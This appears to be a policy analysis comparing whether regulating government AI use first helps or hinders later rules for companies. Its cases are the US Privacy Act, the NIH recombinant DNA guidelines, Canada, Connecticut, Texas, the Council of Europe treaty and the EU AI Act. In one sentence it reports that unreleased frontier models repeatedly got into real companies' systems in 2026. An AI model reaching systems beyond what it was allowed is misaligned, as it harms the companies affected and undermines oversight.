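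One prediction is that regulating one group first makes it easier to regulate the other. Officials who check a benefits agency's fraud tool learn how to question vendors. The tests they write can become standards that a later law applies to companies, and voters get used to rules for AI.

The rival prediction is that regulating one group first reduces the pressure to regulate the other. Legislators can tell voters that they have dealt with AI, campaigners move on to other issues, and the unregulated group can argue that the existing rules are enough. Vilas Dhar, who runs a charitable foundation, warns in a foreword to the index by Adams and colleagues that once nearly every government has some commitment on AI, "the pressure to turn that commitment into protection can begin to fade". Dhar is worried about promises that governments never carry out, but pressure to keep a promise to regulate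 the other group later could fade in the same way.

Both predictions are about causes, so checking whether a second law followed isn't enough to test them. The second law might have passed without the first, or failed for reasons unrelated to it.

### The Privacy Act of 1974

In May 1974 Senator Sam Ervin introduced a bill on personal records that covered federal, state and local government as well as private organizations. By the time President Ford signed it as the Privacy Act on 31 December 1974, it applied almost entirely to federal agencies and to contractors that ran record systems for them. Agencies had to disclose what kinds of records they kept and let people see and correct the records about them. The Senate committee wanted more evidence before it legislated for companies, so Congress created the Privacy Protection Study Commission to collect it.

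In July 1977, after studying how agencies were carrying out the Act, the commission advised against extending the Act in its existing form to companies. It recommended separate rules for banks, insurers, doctors and others. This fits the optimistic prediction that people would learn from the first step, but they learned that companies needed a different kind of law.

Congress then passed such laws slowly and one industry at a time. In 1988 it passed a law protecting video rental records because a newspaper had published a list of films rented by Robert Bork, a Supreme Court nominee. Most doctors and hospitals didn't have to follow national privacy rules for medical records until April 2003, nearly 26 years after the commission's report. More than half a century after the Privacy Act, Congress still hasn't passed a general privacy law for companies.

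The timing weakens this as evidence for the pessimistic prediction. Congress took companies out of Ervin's bill before the Act passed, so the Act can't have caused that decision by relieving pressure. Whatever made it hard to regulate companies in 1974 probably also made it hard in 1984.

Canada also regulated government first, but it later regulated companies too. Its Privacy Act has bound federal institutions since 1983, and Parliament passed a privacy statute for companies 17 years later, in 2000. It did so in large part because a European law restricted sending personal data to countries with weak protection, and Canadian companies stood to lose business if Parliament did nothing.

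The United States didn't strictly regulate agencies first either. Congress had already regulated credit bureaus in 1970, so one could argue that American privacy law started with companies.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s scientists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some of them worried about creating a dangerous microbe by accident. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines that banned some experiments, set four levels of laboratory containment for the rest, and generally limited cultures to ten liters. A university that broke these rules could lose its NIH grants, but a company that took no federal money could legally ignore the guidelines.

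In 1977 members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to regulate recombinant DNA research, and the leading ones would have covered private laboratories too. None became law. Many scientists lobbied against them, and new evidence suggested that the research was safer than people had feared. NIH instead set up a voluntary program in which companies could submit projects for review while keeping their trade secrets. Most companies seem to have cooperated, partly because they wanted approval to grow cultures much larger than ten liters.

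In 1977, Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the NIH guidelines, with some additions, compulsory for every laboratory in the city. New York and Maryland also passed their own laws without waiting for Congress. In 1986, the White House decided how federal agencies would use existing statutes to regulate biotechnology products.

Each prediction was partly right. The guidelines gave cities, states and companies a text to copy, which is how a first step is supposed to set standards. But voluntary cooperation weakened the argument for a federal law, and Congress never passed one.

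In this case that did little harm, because the danger turned out to be smaller than expected. Evidence of danger from frontier AI, by contrast, grew in 2026, when unreleased models repeatedly got into real companies' systems. The comparison is also loose because most of the laboratories the guidelines covered belonged to universities, so NIH was attaching conditions to its funding, much as GSA now does with its contracts, rather than giving orders to government offices.

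### Canada's directive and the bill that died

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, the source of the risk questionnaire described earlier, took effect in April 2019. It applies to federal departments that use software to make or support administrative decisions about people. It excludes national security systems.

In June 2022, a little over three years later, the government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of a larger bill. The act would have bound companies that develop or manage "high-impact" systems and, for the worst offenses, set fines of up to C$25 million or 5 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. It excluded federal government institutions. The bill died in committee when Parliament's session ended in January 2025.

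The directive did create expertise. In *AI Procurement Checklists*, Zick, Kortz and colleagues (2024) compared it with a similar checklist from the World Economic Forum and talked to officials who had seen such checklists used in Canada, Brazil and Singapore. Some of these governments had technical units that helped other agencies, and the most sophisticated sometimes built evaluation tools for many agencies to share.

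Some of what such a unit learns would be just as useful to a regulator of companies. In one of Zick and colleagues' examples, a vendor shows that its tool for predicting reoffending is equally accurate for Black and white people, but the tool's errors overstate the risk for Black people and understate it for white people. An official who has seen this will know to ask any company in which direction its tool errs for each group.

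Even so, the knowledge didn't spread far. Officials told the researchers that some agencies had never heard of the checklists they were supposed to complete. And the units could give each purchase a lot of attention only because agencies were buying just a few AI systems a year.

In Canada, the Treasury Board ran the directive, while the industry department was responsible for the bill. Departments had been scoring their own systems for three years by the time of the bill, yet it left the meaning of "high-impact" to later regulations, and critics attacked it as vague. People writing the second set of rules can hardly learn from the first if they work in a different department and don't use its results.

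There is little evidence that the directive made Canadians feel that companies needed no rules. The bill was vague and moved slowly, and the prime minister's resignation ended it.

### Connecticut gets there on the third attempt

Connecticut offers the best support for the optimistic prediction. It was the first state to regulate its own use of AI, according to Mahdavi and Ferguson's *Connecticut takes a first stab at regulating government use of AI*. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence, Automated Decision-Making and Personal Data Privacy* (2023) required a yearly public inventory of the AI systems that state agencies use. From February 2024, agencies also had to assess whether a new AI system would discriminate unlawfully before introducing it.

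The Act also prepared for later regulation of companies by creating a working group to recommend, among other things, how the state should regulate AI in the private sector. The group had until February 2024 to report. The Act gave companies a large say in its work by reserving four of the ten voting seats for the AI industry, its business users and their trade associations.

What followed took three legislative sessions:

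1. **2024:** Senator James Maroney's bill on bias in private AI passed the Senate 24–12. Newsday (2024) reported that Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto because he feared that the bill would stifle innovation and make Connecticut an outlier. The House never voted on it.
2. **2025:** Maroney tried again and accepted a late deal that narrowed the bill. It won support from both parties in the Senate, but the House didn't take it up after another veto threat, according to CT Mirror (2025).
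3. **2026:** A third bill passed, and Lamont approved it on 27 May, 11 days short of three years after the first law.

The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) covers companion chatbots, software that influences hiring and firing, and frontier developers. It is less ambitious than the failed bills. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* (2026) explains that the law combines several targeted duties, whereas the earlier approach had one framework for all high-risk AI.

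For frontier developers, the targeted duties amount to whistleblower protection. A company may not punish staff for reporting a catastrophic risk, and by January 2027 a large one must give its safety staff an anonymous way to report. The law doesn't require safety tests or a published framework. The civil penalty is at most $1,000 per violation, which is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. A developer that loses in court can also owe the state's legal costs.

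The 2026 law also tightened the existing rules for agencies. If a Connecticut benefits agency buys a fraud-detection tool and wants to start using it on 1 March 2027, it must complete an impact assessment and post it online at least 60 days earlier, by 31 December 2026. The inventory must now list each system's known risks, although agencies need to supply the details only "to the extent practicable". Regulating the second group gave legislators a chance to improve the rules for the first, a possibility that neither prediction includes.

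It is unclear how much credit the 2023 law deserves for the later legislation. The 2024 bill came out of two years of task force meetings, according to Newsday (2024), so some of that work seems to have begun before the 2023 law passed. The frontier provisions appear to come from California's SB 53, since they use the same thresholds of 10^26 computing operations and $500 million in revenue, and a similar but narrower definition of catastrophic risk. Connecticut officials couldn't have learned those thresholds from checking their own agencies' software.

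The two failures don't support the pessimistic prediction either. Lamont didn't argue that the state had already done enough by regulating itself. CBIA's *AI Regulatory Measure Fails* (2025), a business association's account, mentions a shared concern about different rules in every state. Lamont could have raised that objection just as easily without the 2023 law.

Maroney's persistence probably mattered, because a study needs someone in the legislature who wants to use it. Both the Privacy Act and Connecticut's first law ordered a study of private companies, but Ervin left the Senate before the federal commission started, while Maroney stayed and reintroduced his bill every year.

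### What Texas kept

Texas started with a plan for both groups. Representative Giovanni Capriglione's original draft of the *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* covered "certain business entities and state agencies". In December 2024 he introduced a version with heavy duties for companies that make or use high-risk AI. He replaced it within about three months, after industry objected.

MultiState's *Texas AI Bill 2.0* (2025) compares the two bills. Capriglione dropped the impact assessments for companies and kept several other rules for government alone. The governor signed the result in June 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The final text, the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, divides up the duties like this:

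| Rule | Government bodies | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are dealing with AI | Yes | Health care providers only |
| No social scoring | Yes | No |
| Limits on identifying people from biometric data | Yes | Not under this rule; an older Texas law covers commercial use |
| No AI meant to encourage self-harm, violence or crime | Yes | Yes |
| No AI meant to discriminate unlawfully | Yes | Yes, with exceptions for banks and insurers |

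The biometric rule forbids a government body to identify someone from biometric data without consent, but only "if the gathering would infringe on any right" that the person already has under other law. The police could therefore keep using a face-recognition system that was legal before the Act.

It is too early to say whether a second step will follow, because the Texas legislature holds regular sessions only in odd-numbered years and hasn't had one since the Act passed. But the Act already overrides any city or county rule on the use of AI, so Austin couldn't bind companies that use AI today the way Cambridge could bind private laboratories in 1977 when Congress didn't. This is the clearest case of a first step getting in the way of a second, and the obstacle is an ordinary preemption clause, which applies regardless of how the public feels about AI.

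### One treaty, two standards

The Council of Europe is a human rights organization separate from the European Union, with 46 member countries. It opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024, and countries outside Europe can join.

Under Article 3, a country that joins must apply the convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. It must also "address risks and impacts" from other companies in a way that fits the convention's purpose. It can either apply the convention's obligations to them or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it has chosen. Countries may exempt activities that protect national security, and the convention does not cover national defense.

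Suppose two countries join the treaty. One passes a law that gives people harmed by a bank's AI the same remedies as people harmed by a welfare office's. The other declares that its existing consumer law and some voluntary guidance are appropriate measures. Both could plausibly claim to comply. The treaty lets a country change its declaration later but sets no date for doing so. The second country could point to its membership whenever someone asked it to do more, which is roughly what Dhar fears.

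### Europe puts both steps in one law

The EU's AI Act is the main example of the opposite order, though it doesn't follow that order exactly. Its first bans, some of which bind public authorities, took effect in February 2025, six months before the duties for model developers. The rules for high-risk systems come last.

Legislators wrote all these dates into the original Act, so the second step needed no new vote, but they still postponed it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the start for uses such as policing and benefits by 16 months, to December 2027.

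The reasons for the delay cast doubt on the optimistic prediction. The regulation's preamble begins with the idea that experience with the parts already in force can inform the rest. It then attributes the heavy burden of compliance to late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities. The first step was supposed to produce standards and staff, but the second had to wait because Europe didn't have enough of either. Supervising a few model developers from Brussels evidently did little to prepare 27 countries to inspect hospitals and police forces.

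Public authorities also have a later deadline for older systems, but this rule is stricter than the one for companies. If a bank and a benefits agency both install high-risk AI in November 2027, just before the rules start, the bank can go on using its system indefinitely without complying, unless the design changes significantly. The agency's system must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not it changes. If they wait until January 2028 to install the systems, both must comply from the start. Here the legislators held government to the higher standard that Adams and colleagues want, though only after a long wait.

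The Act sets no such date for armies, because it excludes AI used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. If a defense ministry used one model both to pick targets and to screen civilian job applicants, the Act could cover the screening but not the targeting. To regulate military users as a second step, Europe would need separate laws, probably national ones.

### How much seven cases can prove

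| Case | Who came first | Did the second step follow? | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Privacy Act | Federal agencies, 1974 | Only for some industries | No general law after almost 52 years |
| US DNA guidelines | Federally funded laboratories, 1976 | No federal statute; a voluntary program, then existing product laws | 10 years to the 1986 framework |
| Canada's AI directive | Federal departments, 2019 | Bill failed | Introduced after 3 years, dead after almost 6 |
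| Connecticut | State agencies, 2023 | Yes, but narrow | Just under 3 years |
| Texas | Mainly state and local government, 2025 | Not yet | 17 months so far |
| Council of Europe convention | Public authorities, under firmer duties, 2024 | Each country decides | No deadline |
| EU AI Act | Mostly model developers, 2025 | Scheduled for civilian government uses; none for the military | 2 years 4 months for new systems, 5 years for old ones |

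Only the first four cases put government bodies or government-funded laboratories first and have had time to show a result. In one of them, Connecticut, legislators passed a new law covering companies across several industries. Four cases are too few to tell much about the optimistic prediction, even though only one fits it. One success in four is consistent with a second law following half the time, since four cases would then produce one success or none about 31 percent of the time. It is also consistent with a second law following only a tenth of the time, since at least one success would then turn up about 34 percent of the time.

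The result also depends on what counts as a second step. Someone worried about catastrophic risk might say that whistleblower protection with a $1,000 penalty hardly regulates frontier developers and count no successes, while someone worried about privacy might include the American laws on medical and video records and count two.

The cases aren't independent either. MultiState notes that Capriglione worked closely with a multistate group of legislators that Maroney led, and that his first bill borrowed from Maroney's. They also aren't a fair sample, because they are well-known examples, several of which became known because something went wrong. Prabhakar and colleagues warn that their hand-picked set of eight jurisdictions can't show how common anything is among governments, and the same limit applies to these cases.

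The bigger problem is that companies' power to get themselves removed from bills can explain both why rules tend to bind government first and why a second law for companies tends to fail. In Washington in 1974 and in Texas in 2025, legislators began with a bill covering both government and companies, then removed most of what applied to companies. There may never have been enough pressure to regulate companies, so the lack of a second law doesn't show that the government rules relieved that pressure.

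A better test would compare American states. Researchers could list the states that had regulated their own use of AI by the end of 2025, for example, match each with a politically similar state that hadn't, and count how many in each group had regulated private developers by 2030. There should be plenty of material, since MultiState was tracking 902 AI bills in 48 states during the 2025 sessions. If the first group regulated developers more often, that would support the optimistic prediction, but if it did so less often, the first step probably relieves pressure.

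Legislators who can't wait until 2030 could copy Europe and put both steps in the first law, with a date for each. A date may slip, as Europe's did, but a group that wants a delay then has to persuade legislators to vote for one. In Canada, the companies avoided regulation because Parliament's session ended.
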